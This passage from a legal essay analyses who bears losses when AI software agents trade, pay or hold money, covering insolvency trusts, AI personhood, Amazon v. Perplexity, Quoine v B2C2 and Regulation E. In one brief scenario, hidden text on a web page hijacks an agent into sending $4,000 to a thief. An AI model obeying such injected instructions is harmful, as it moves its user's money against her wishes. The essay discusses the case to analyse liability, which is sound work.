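As an exception, some secured lenders can come ahead of customers, such as a bank that has control of customers' shares the broker pledged to it. Pledging shares that customers had fully paid for would normally violate Rule 15c3-3, but the bank could still have priority. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, a nonprofit that Congress created, covers up to $500,000 per customer for cash and securities missing from a failed member broker, including up to $250,000 for cash. It doesn't cover money that a software agent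 lost through bad trades.

Tokens can also come under Article 8 if a firm that maintains securities accounts expressly agrees with its customers to treat the tokens as "financial assets". A wallet provider that maintains such accounts could therefore give Ana much of the same protection by contract, but one that only supplies wallet software probably could not.

### New statutes for crypto

Section 701 of the CLARITY Act, a US bill, would protect crypto customers more directly by treating crypto held for them as customer property when a stockbroker or commodity broker is liquidated. Croke Fairchild argues that this would protect even customers who had signed a clause like the one in Celsius's terms. But a court might decide that crypto the firm owns outright is not held "for" customers. The section also would not help Ana if her wallet provider were not liquidated as a broker. Under another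 section, summarised in the Senate Banking Committee's *Section-by-Section* (2026), digital commodities would not count as securities under the law that protects customers of failed brokers.

None of this is law yet. The bill lost a Senate vote on September 15, as Nam (2026) reported in *This bill could reshape crypto in America*. The 49–50 vote was on a motion to take up the bill, which was still pending in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

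The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* is much shorter, with one operative section. It provides that a thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. The Act took effect in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on December 2, 2025.

English courts had already treated crypto as property, but no upper court had settled the point, according to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*. The Act removes the objection that a token cannot be property because it fits neither of the old categories. It leaves the courts to decide which things belong in the new category and what rights people have in them.

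The Act makes it easier to argue that a provider holds Ana's tokens on trust, because a trust needs property. But it does not make any provider a trustee. A clause like Celsius's could still defeat her claim, because a person who owns tokens can also transfer ownership of them.

### When a software agent pools users' money

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each give $10,000 of stablecoins to a provider whose software agent trades all the tokens together from one wallet. The provider has the only key.

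If the terms state that the provider holds the pool for its users in proportion to their shares, the arrangement is probably a trust. Cryptopia had to follow its users' instructions, whereas this provider's software chooses the trades, but that difference need not rule out a trust because trustees often have discretion over investments. If the terms give the provider title and promise each user a balance, the provider probably only owes them a debt.

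If the terms don't specify a trust or a debt, a court would look at how the provider behaved, including who gets the profits. Cryptopia never suggested it would keep the gains on users' coins, and Gendall counted that in favor of a trust. A provider that pays users a fixed 5% and keeps the rest looks like a borrower, while one that passes on all gains and losses, minus a fee, looks more like a trustee.

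Whether software chose the trades should not affect what a person gets back when the holder fails. Cryptopia's software recorded trades and updated balances automatically, which helped the users because the database showed what the company held for them. In Celsius, the court based its reasoning on the contract, so the reasoning would have been the same if a program had made every loan.

The nearest real case is Dasset, another failed New Zealand exchange. It pooled customers' dollars in one bank account and their crypto in one master account at another exchange, and kept very poor records. The liquidators found 30 unexplained withdrawals worth over US$5 million, and only about NZ$600,000 of crypto was left. Gendall (2025), in *Ruscoe (Digital Asset Exchange Limited)*, still found a trust. Dasset's terms placed customers' dollars on trust and treated the crypto as theirs, and the mixing was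 due to mismanagement, not to a belief that Dasset owned the assets.

The records did affect how customers shared the loss. Gendall could not separate the coins by type, as had been done in Cryptopia, so all customers shared one pool in proportion to their claims. Gendall rejected an older rule, "first in, first out", which treats the earliest deposits as the first lost, and let the liquidators take their reasonable costs from the pool.

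Suppose Ben deposited his $10,000 in January and Ana deposited hers in June. A thief took $8,000 in July, and Carla deposited her $10,000 in August. If the provider then fails with $22,000 in the pool, the three methods give these results, before costs and ignoring trading gains and losses:

| User | First in, first out | Cryptopia: loss shared by users at the time of the theft | Dasset: one pool shared by all |
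|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | $2,000 | $6,000 | $7,333 |
| Ana | $10,000 | $6,000 | $7,333 |
| Carla | $10,000 | $10,000 | $7,333 |

The Cryptopia method seems fairest, because Carla had nothing in the pool at the time of the theft. But it works only if the provider can show who held what in July, and without those records Carla loses $2,667.

A US court might be stricter if the provider had mixed the pool with its own money. Customers usually have to trace trust money into what remains. If the mixed account fell to $5,000 at some point, they can generally claim no more than $5,000 as trust property, even if the provider later added its own money.

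A separate wallet for each user would avoid most of these problems, because a theft from Ben's wallet would not affect Ana's and nobody would have to trace anything. It would not protect her if the terms gave the provider title to her tokens. If only Ana has the key, the provider does not hold her tokens, and its bankruptcy does not affect her ownership. But the agent may stop running, and she would have to notice and close any open trades herself.

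## Whether software can be an agent, an owner or a trustee

Cryptopia and Celsius were companies, so courts could treat them as trustees or debtors. But under current US law, a program cannot be a legal agent, own property or serve as a trustee, even if it can move money, because it is not a legal person. A legal person is a human being, company or other entity that can have its own rights and obligations.

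For agency, the usual argument goes like this:

1. An agent in law must be a person, who agrees to act for the principal and can owe her duties.
2. A computer program is not a person.
3. So a program is not an agent in law. It is an instrument of whoever uses it.

### The Restatement's definition

The first premise comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, published in 2006. It does not bind courts, but they often follow it. Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship to which two persons must agree, and in which the agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control".

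In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, the Duke law professor who led the drafting, explains that almost any person, even a minor, can be an agent in law, given some minimum of physical and mental ability. Ana's 15-year-old nephew could sell her car for her, although a contract to buy one for himself might not bind him. A program could not be her agent in law, even if it had far better information about car prices, because an agent must be a person.

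This makes more sense given that agency gives the principal claims against the agent. If the nephew secretly keeps part of the price, Ana can sue him for it. A program cannot owe her anything, so if it were her agent, she would have no one to bring a claim against.

The Restatement's definition of a person covers individuals, organizations, governments and any other entity with the legal capacity to have rights and obligations. According to a comment on the definition, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Wu 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). DeMott compares them to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user under agency law are the same as with any other tool.

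Software could become a legal person through legislation, but not just by becoming more capable. Companies have no minds, yet they are persons because legislatures made them so. If a legislature gave software the same legal capacity, the Restatement's definition would cover it.

I think the weakest step is the last one.<br>

Calling a software agent an instrument does not settle whose instrument it is because, unlike a typewriter, it arguably has two users at once. Ana gives it a goal, while the provider runs it, configures it and can change how it behaves.

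### "Electronic agents"

Two US statutes on electronic commerce, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, use the term "electronic agent". UETA, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines the term to cover a program "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, in whole or in part without review by an individual. The definition does not require the program to consent to anything or owe anyone a duty, so it does not establish that software can be an agent in the legal sense.

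DeMott points out that neither statute's definition of "person" includes electronic agents. UETA's official commentary calls the electronic agent a machine and a tool. The statutes use the term "electronic agent" mainly so that a contract can be valid even if no human looked at it when the program made it.

If Ana turns off trade approval, her software agent fits UETA's definition of an "electronic agent", but it may not fit for orders she reviews. The software is not legally her agent in either case.

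UETA's drafters foresaw something like today's software. Their 1999 comments suggested that programs might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and that courts could then interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. That might bring more programs within the term, but it would not make any of them a person.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, a federal appeals court applied the main US anti-hacking statute to a software agent for the first time. The case concerned Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity chose not to label the Assistant's traffic as coming from an AI agent. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist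 letter, then sued in November 2025.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, and it also lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. She found that Amazon had probably not authorized the access and that the account holders' permission did not change this, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which a rival social network needed Facebook's permission as well as the users' once Facebook had told it to stop.

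The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put it on hold during the appeal.

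At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as a user handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy", he said, according to Stockopedia. Perplexity preferred to compare the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that when a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, such as what to click, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser on the user's own computer. The browser communicates with Amazon's servers, which Perplexity's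 servers never contact directly. The panel therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The panel also held that the Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

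This much-quoted line is narrower than it seems. It excludes the Assistant from "whoever" but not Perplexity, because the definition the panel cited includes companies. A burglar who opens a window with a crowbar has still broken in, although the crowbar is not a person. The panel needed the facts about the servers to decide that the shopper, not Perplexity, was using the tool.

The panel was also cautious because, under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and because Amazon's reading could have made shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in.

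The holding covers only "access" under the CFAA and its California counterpart, on the evidence at an early stage of the case. The panel wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left open tort claims and the question of whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. A footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate its users through its terms of service. The panel did not decide whether Perplexity owed its users any duty.

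Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If that statement concerns how the Assistant communicates with Amazon, the August ruling could lose its factual basis.

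Unlike Comet, Ana's software agent may run on the provider's servers, which would send her orders straight to Robinhood. Robinhood has agreed to such connections, so nobody would have a hacking claim. But the panel's main reason for treating the user as the actor would not apply. Wu points out that agents are increasingly moving to providers' servers, and argues that where a machine is located is a poor way to decide who acted. That seems right, since Ana would have given the same instruction and risked the same money wherever the agent ran.

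### Owning property and serving as trustee

Ownership is a set of rights, and only a person can have rights. The software in an agent wallet may be able to send all of Ana's tokens anywhere, but it has no title to them. Title stays with Ana, or goes to the provider if she agreed to terms like Celsius's.

A program also can't be sued, although DeMott notes that maritime law sometimes makes ships themselves liable. That works because a court can seize a ship and sell it. Selling a copy of a program would rarely raise enough to pay a judgment. The program's wallet may contain money, but that money belongs to somebody, in Ana's case probably the person who is suing.

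A trustee must be able to do more than an owner. She must hold title for the beneficiary, accept the duties of the office, account to a court, and pay compensation from her own assets if she breaches those duties. A program can do the bookkeeping, but it has no legal capacity to do any of these things.

If Ana's will named her software agent as trustee for her nephew, a court would normally appoint a human or a trust company instead, because a trust does not usually fail for lack of a trustee. If she tried to transfer the money to the software during her lifetime, she would probably still own it, because there would be no legal person to receive title. A human trustee can use software to help manage a trust, which raises questions about delegation and care.

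### State laws against AI personhood

Some legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Section 5-346 of the Idaho Code, enacted in 2022, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants and astronomical objects, among other things.

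Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, prevent them from owning property such as financial accounts, and bar them from serving as company officers or directors. Like other bills from the 2025–2026 session, it lapses at the end of December 2026 unless it has become law.

These measures would change little for Ana, because software has no personhood in the other states either. They mainly stop judges or agencies from granting it without the legislature. Under these measures, her software cannot be responsible for what it does with the money, but they do not specify who is.

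### Companies without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks software could get much of the benefit of personhood without a new statute. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), Bayern proposes using a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. A human founds an LLC as its only member and transfers assets to it. The operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, requires it to do whatever a program decides. The founder then resigns. The company still exists and owns the assets, but it has no members, and the program runs it.

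LLC statutes are generally written for companies that have members. Under the uniform act that many states have used as a model, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. If a court disagreed, two companies might each become the sole member of the other, which would give both a member but no human owner.

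Matthew Scherer rejected this reading of the LLC statutes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Lynn LoPucki accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies were possible, but warned that criminals could use them to hide, that the threat of prison would not deter a program, and that states competing for incorporation business would have little reason to close the loophole.

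Scherer's side has the stronger argument about what legislators intended, since a rule that dissolves companies without members suggests that legislators did not want such companies to last. Bayern has a reasonable argument from the text, because LLC law gives founders wide freedom to write their own rules. But a court would probably be reluctant to let founders use that freedom to remove every accountable human.

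Even if Bayern is right, the company would be the legal person, and the software would be its instrument. Idaho's and Utah's laws might therefore not prevent the arrangement, because they deny personhood to AI, not to companies that AI runs. Ohio's bill would come closer to preventing it by barring AI from company management.

The arrangement would be bad for Ana because if she put her $10,000 into such a company and resigned, the company would own the money and she would have no membership interest in the company. Someone harmed by the company could sue it, and a court could appoint a receiver to take over its assets. But if only the program had the private key, the receiver might be unable to move the tokens, and there might be no human whom the court could order to hand over the key.

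### Borrowing agency rules

Other scholars would apply parts of agency law to software without making it a person. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, treats AI systems as "agents-servants", by analogy with the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. The analogy is attractive because employers are liable even though they can't predict everything an employee will do, and people who deploy software agents can't fully predict what those agents will do either.

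The analogy between software and a legal agent requires a principal, and there may be several candidates. With Robinhood's in-app agent, Ana, the customer, sets the goal, Robinhood operates the tools and interface, and OpenAI or Anthropic trained the model. Lior discusses this problem of multiple principals, which the comparison with a typewriter leaves out.

Applying the whole employer-liability rule to software could also leave victims worse off. An employer is generally not liable when an employee goes on a "frolic", a purely personal errand. If software could go on a frolic, a provider might escape liability when its agent behaved most strangely, and the victim could not sue the software instead. DeMott rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic. A version of the rule for software should probably omit the frolic exception.

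Wu avoids this difficulty by applying agency rules to the provider. Wu's test is on whose behalf the software was acting. If Ana tells her agent to buy headphones, the provider should presumptively share her permission to enter the store. If the provider also uses her login to collect data for its own business, her permission does not cover that. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Wu cites, take a similar approach to intent. They argue that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards of conduct.

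This version keeps the useful parts of agency law and applies them to someone who can pay. But Wu's article is about permission to enter websites, where agency helps the provider. A provider might rely on Ana's permission when a store objects, then point to terms of use that disclaim any duty to her. Courts that adopt Wu's approach should be wary of this, because under agency law a person who accepts authority to act for someone else normally also accepts a duty of loyalty to them.

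## Authority and mistake: when a person is bound by what the software did

Under agency law, a deal that a human agent makes for Ana binds her if he had actual or apparent authority to make it. He has actual authority if her words or conduct lead him reasonably to believe that she wants him to do the act. He has apparent authority if her words or conduct lead the other side reasonably to believe that he is authorized. Suppose Ana tells her nephew to sell her car for at least $8,000, and tells a buyer only that her nephew is handling the sale. If he accepts $7,000, he has no actual authority for that price, but the buyer reasonably thinks he does. The sale binds Ana, and she can claim the missing $1,000 from her nephew. She can also adopt an unauthorized deal afterward, for example by keeping the money once she knows what he did.

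A program cannot owe Ana $1,000, and it probably has no beliefs a court could assess. Courts reach similar results by treating the program's acts as those of the person who used it. Ana told Robinhood to accept orders from her software agent in her connected account, so Robinhood can treat those orders as hers, much as the buyer could rely on her nephew. If she notices an unwanted trade and keeps the shares hoping they will rise, she has probably adopted the trade.

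Whether the order matched Ana's instruction is a separate dispute, mainly between her and the provider. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a software agent that books a flight meeting all the user's criteria, but with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. A human travel agent would probably lack actual authority to book that flight, because no reasonable person would think the traveler wanted it. A court could likewise ask how a reasonable reader would have understood an instruction to software.

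### The insurer's computer

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit considered an insurance policy that a computer had reinstated. Bockhorst had let his car insurance lapse. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, 1969, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check to State Farm's local agent and told him about the accident. The agent received the check around 1 p.m. and forwarded it without mentioning the accident or when the check had arrived. Without either fact, State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

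State Farm argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse coverage, because a computer process had unavoidably reinstated the policy. The court held State Farm to the policy, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." It also treated the company as knowing about the accident because a claims adjuster and a claims superintendent knew by October 6, even if the division that ran the computer did not.

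The facts were unusually bad for State Farm. Its employees knew about the accident before the notice went out on October 10, and the company then waited more than a month to tell Bockhorst that he wasn't covered. The case would have been harder if no human at State Farm had known about the accident.

### Contracts and errors under UETA

Under UETA, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing, as *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a bank trade group, notes. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. UETA's official commentary makes that attribution, treating the actions of a person's electronic agent as the person's own.

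UETA also lets individuals undo some errors. Suppose Ana orders 1,000 lamps instead of 100 from a store's automated checkout, which gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She can cancel the order if she promptly notifies the store, takes reasonable steps to return the lamps, and has not used or benefited from them. The store cannot remove this right in its terms.

The rule is much less useful to Ana if her software agent orders the 1,000 lamps. It covers errors that an individual makes in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and Ana never dealt with the store's checkout herself. A confirmation page would also defeat her claim, even if only her software received it.

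She might have a better argument against the provider. If she mistyped her instruction, and the software agent counts as the provider's program, she made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. She might then be able to cancel her instruction to the provider, but not the purchase from the store. Ordinary contract law governs mistakes that UETA's rule does not cover.

### Quoine v B2C2: 250 times the market rate

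The leading case on mistakes in trades between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a crypto exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. A program called the Quoter read prices on other exchanges and placed these orders. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update the Quoter. The Quoter then stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the alert for such failures was off.

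Over the next six days, the number of remaining orders fell. B2C2, a trading firm, ran its own program on the exchange. The program normally set prices using the 20 best orders there and would fail if there were too few, so B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On April 19, the exchange's software calculated from the nearly empty order book that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market rate, the ether was worth

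309.25 × 0.04 ≈ 12.4 bitcoin,

so B2C2 received about 250 times its value. The exchange's software did not check whether the customers could pay. One of them, Pulsar, had about 13.5 bitcoin, and the software sold roughly 3,000 on its behalf.

At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took back the bitcoin. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not given customers proper notice of the statement as a contract term.

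### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defense was that the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. If the other party should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

Four of the five judges rejected the defense. They held that the customers were not mistaken about a term, because their orders were to buy at the best available price and the software did so. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances of the trade.

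The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case there had been a relevant mistake. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades at the time. But its program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges looked at what Boonen, who wrote it, knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They accepted that he was not trying to exploit one. He had lowered the price twice, to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and had included it mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

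In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the code. The majority on appeal also counted what he learned afterwards, up to the moment of the contract, and what whoever was running the program knew. Otherwise a trader who discovered that his program was profiting from other people's mistakes could safely leave it on.

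### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, objected that Boonen could have known about the mistake in advance only by "prophetic foresight". Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. B2C2's email showed that it recognized a major error as soon as it saw the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. He would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

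The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to check the price before a trade became final. That is a good argument when a price is merely bad, because a trader who could cancel bad trades afterward would keep only the good ones. It is weaker when the price is 250 times the market rate and B2C2 lost only a windfall. Mance's test would be harder to apply at twice the market rate, or after a resale, and B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

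US stock exchanges have rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades, so Ana is less exposed to this problem with shares than with crypto.

### The failed trust claim

B2C2 also claimed that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it. The trial judge agreed, mainly because Quoine kept customers' assets separate from its own. All five appeal judges disagreed. Separation alone does not show an intention to create a trust. The balances in Quoine's database also did not have to match the bitcoin in its wallet, and Quoine would buy more if the wallet held too little, an arrangement the court thought resembled a bank deposit. Quoine's risk statement had also warned that customers might not get their assets back if it went bankrupt.

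B2C2 still won its contract claim, and because the exchange was solvent, it could recover without a trust. The court left open whether bitcoin can be held on trust.

### When nobody wrote the rule

Boonen could explain his program's price because he had chosen it, but nobody chooses in advance every price that Ana's software agent will accept. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and the engineers who train it can't tell from those numbers what it will do in a particular trade. The model may also respond differently to the same input, because the software usually selects its words partly at random. The *Quoine* majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for an AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

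If a court applied the majority's test to Ana's agent anyway, it would have to decide whose knowledge counts. The model developer's engineers are the closest equivalent to Boonen, but they know nothing about Ana or her trades. The provider writes the agent's standing instructions, and Ana gives it a goal. Since the majority also counted the knowledge of anyone running the program, what Ana and the provider knew seems more relevant than what the engineers knew.

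Suppose a seller lists a $4,000 token for $40 by mistake, and Ana's agent buys it. If Ana told the agent to find pricing errors and buy before sellers noticed, she was trying to exploit this kind of mistake, and a court could hold that against her without understanding how the model works. If she only asked for bargains, she would probably keep the token under the majority's test.

The case would be harder if the agent's log contained the words "this price is probably a typo" but nobody read them until the next day, because a program's output is not a person's knowledge. In *Bockhorst*, the court treated a company as knowing what a convenient inquiry would have revealed, but some of its employees already knew the facts. Courts should probably extend that reasoning to logs that a user or provider could easily monitor. Otherwise, users and providers would benefit from not reading them. Mance's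 test avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to have known about the mistake at the time.

### Payments from a bank account

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It generally does not cover buying shares through a broker, and its application to crypto is unsettled.

US federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, define an unauthorized transfer as one started by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority and with no benefit to the consumer. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. If it can't, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50, and one who takes longer is generally liable for at most $500. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorized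 transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it has unlimited liability for later transfers that a report would have prevented. The consumer's carelessness does not raise these limits.

A large exception is that a transfer is not unauthorized if the consumer gave her "access device" to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, if a consumer gives her card to a relative and he exceeds his authority, she is "fully liable".

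The exception's reference to a "person" probably does not help Ana, even though software is not a person. If the agent is her tool, she made the transfer herself. If the provider made the transfer, she gave the provider her access device.

Suppose Ana has given a software agent access to her bank account, and $4,000 leaves it in one of three ways.

**The agent misreads an instruction.** Ana asks her agent to pay a roofer's $400 bill, and it pays $4,000. The bank owes her nothing. She can ask the roofer to return the extra $3,600, and she may have a claim against the agent's provider. The bank has no easy way to check what she told the agent to pay. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized.

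The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the CFPB to update Regulation E because consumers have no right to dispute errors made when software misreads their instructions. The gap is real, but the software provider would be a better target than the bank, because the provider received the instruction and ran the software.

**A web page hijacks the agent.** In an attack called prompt injection, hidden text on the page tells the agent to send $4,000 to a thief, and the agent does so. The bank would argue that Ana gave the agent access and that it exceeded its authority, so she bears the whole loss. Ana would argue that the thief made the transfer by taking control of her software, as a hacker might take control of her laptop. If she is right, she loses at most $50, or $500 if she doesn't report promptly.

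The CFPB's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud. That does not quite fit Ana's case, because the thief deceived a program and may never have seen her password. Her argument still seems better than the bank's, since the thief chose the amount and the destination. Her argument is strongest if the agent is only a tool. If the thief had instead tricked her nephew into sending the money with her card, the bank could say that he made the transfer and that Ana had given him the card.

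Goodwin calls disputes between users and banks "largely settled", with the user generally responsible after handing over credentials. That is probably right when an agent misreads instructions, but liability is much less settled when an agent is hijacked, which the Consumer Bankers Association treats as an open question. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E.

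**Ana has already revoked the agent's access.** She turned it off in the provider's app, but a fault left the connection open and the agent sent $4,000 the next day. If she also told the bank, the transfer is unauthorized and she should owe nothing, because the $50 and $500 limits apply to transfers made before the bank has notice. If she told only the provider, the bank does not have to reimburse her. That is harsh, since most people would assume that turning the agent off was enough. She should also change her password, because the bank may not be able to tell the agent's login from hers.

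Regulation Z, a separate rule for credit cards, also caps liability for unauthorized use at $50. A charge is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so a charge that results from a misread instruction probably does not count as unauthorized use. But Ana can dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. According to Goodwin, the merchant usually bears that loss in practice.

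Some banks now address these losses in their contracts. Wells Fargo updated its terms in November to make customers responsible for their AI agents (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers through such terms (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026). Consumers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so if a hijacked transfer is legally unauthorized, a bank's terms cannot change that.

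### The business rule

If Ana's design company has its own bank account, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs its bank transfers. The company and the bank can agree on a security procedure, such as a code from a separate device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorized it.

The company can still shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief did not get in through anyone the company trusted with payments or any source the company controlled. That would be difficult to prove if the thief had hijacked the company's own software agent.

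The table assumes that the bank followed a reasonable procedure and that Ana cannot recover the $4,000 from the recipient or the provider.

| What happened | Loss on Ana's personal account under Regulation E | Loss on her company's account under Article 4A |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread her instruction | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| A web page hijacked the agent | Disputed: $4,000, or at most $50 or $500 | Very likely $4,000 |
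| She revoked access and told only the provider | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| She revoked access and told the bank | $0 | Probably $0, if the bank had time to act |

The main difference between the consumer and business rules is in the hijacking case. Congress protected consumers from much of the cost of payment fraud, while under Article 4A businesses are expected to secure their own systems. A freelancer who runs her business from a laptop may be no better at securing it than a consumer, but the business rule applies to her.

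### Lobstar Wilde: recovering a mistaken transfer

No bank backs a payment from an agent wallet, so someone who sends tokens by mistake has to recover them from the recipient. In February 2026, a crypto bot called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger all its holdings of its own token. According to *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026), Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, developed the bot to manage and distribute the tokens. A user on X asked it for 4 SOL, a different cryptocurrency. The bot should have sent 52,439 of its tokens but sent about 52,439,000, worth roughly $250,000. The recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth because there were too few buyers. There was no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer.

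A court would very likely attribute the transfer to Pash, assuming he owned the tokens and ran the bot. But he might still be able to get the tokens back. The law of unjust enrichment generally lets a person recover something he transferred by mistake, unless the recipient has a right to keep it. In *Quoine*, B2C2 had that right because its contracts were valid. The recipient of the Lobstar tokens apparently gave nothing in return, so there was probably no contract to prevent recovery.

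Pash could then claim everything above the intended 52,439 tokens, which were worth about $250. The recipient might reply that Pash had set up a bot to give tokens away and accepted the risk that it would give away too many. A log showing that the bot had calculated 52,439 and then sent a thousand times as many would be strong evidence of a mistake. If the log instead showed that the bot had decided to send everything, Pash would have a weaker case, because choosing how much to give away may have been part of its job.

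The *Quoine* judgment describes a similar Canadian case, *Copytrack v Wall* (2018). A company meant to send an investor its own tokens but sent him ether worth about C$400,000. The court let the company trace and recover the ether, even though it had passed to third parties, without deciding what kind of property it was. In his dissent, Mance also quoted his earlier judgment about a car buyer who received a valuable license plate by mistake. He had held that someone who knows he did not bargain or pay for a benefit, and can easily return it, must return it or pay for it. That reasoning could apply to unsold tokens, which are very easy to return.

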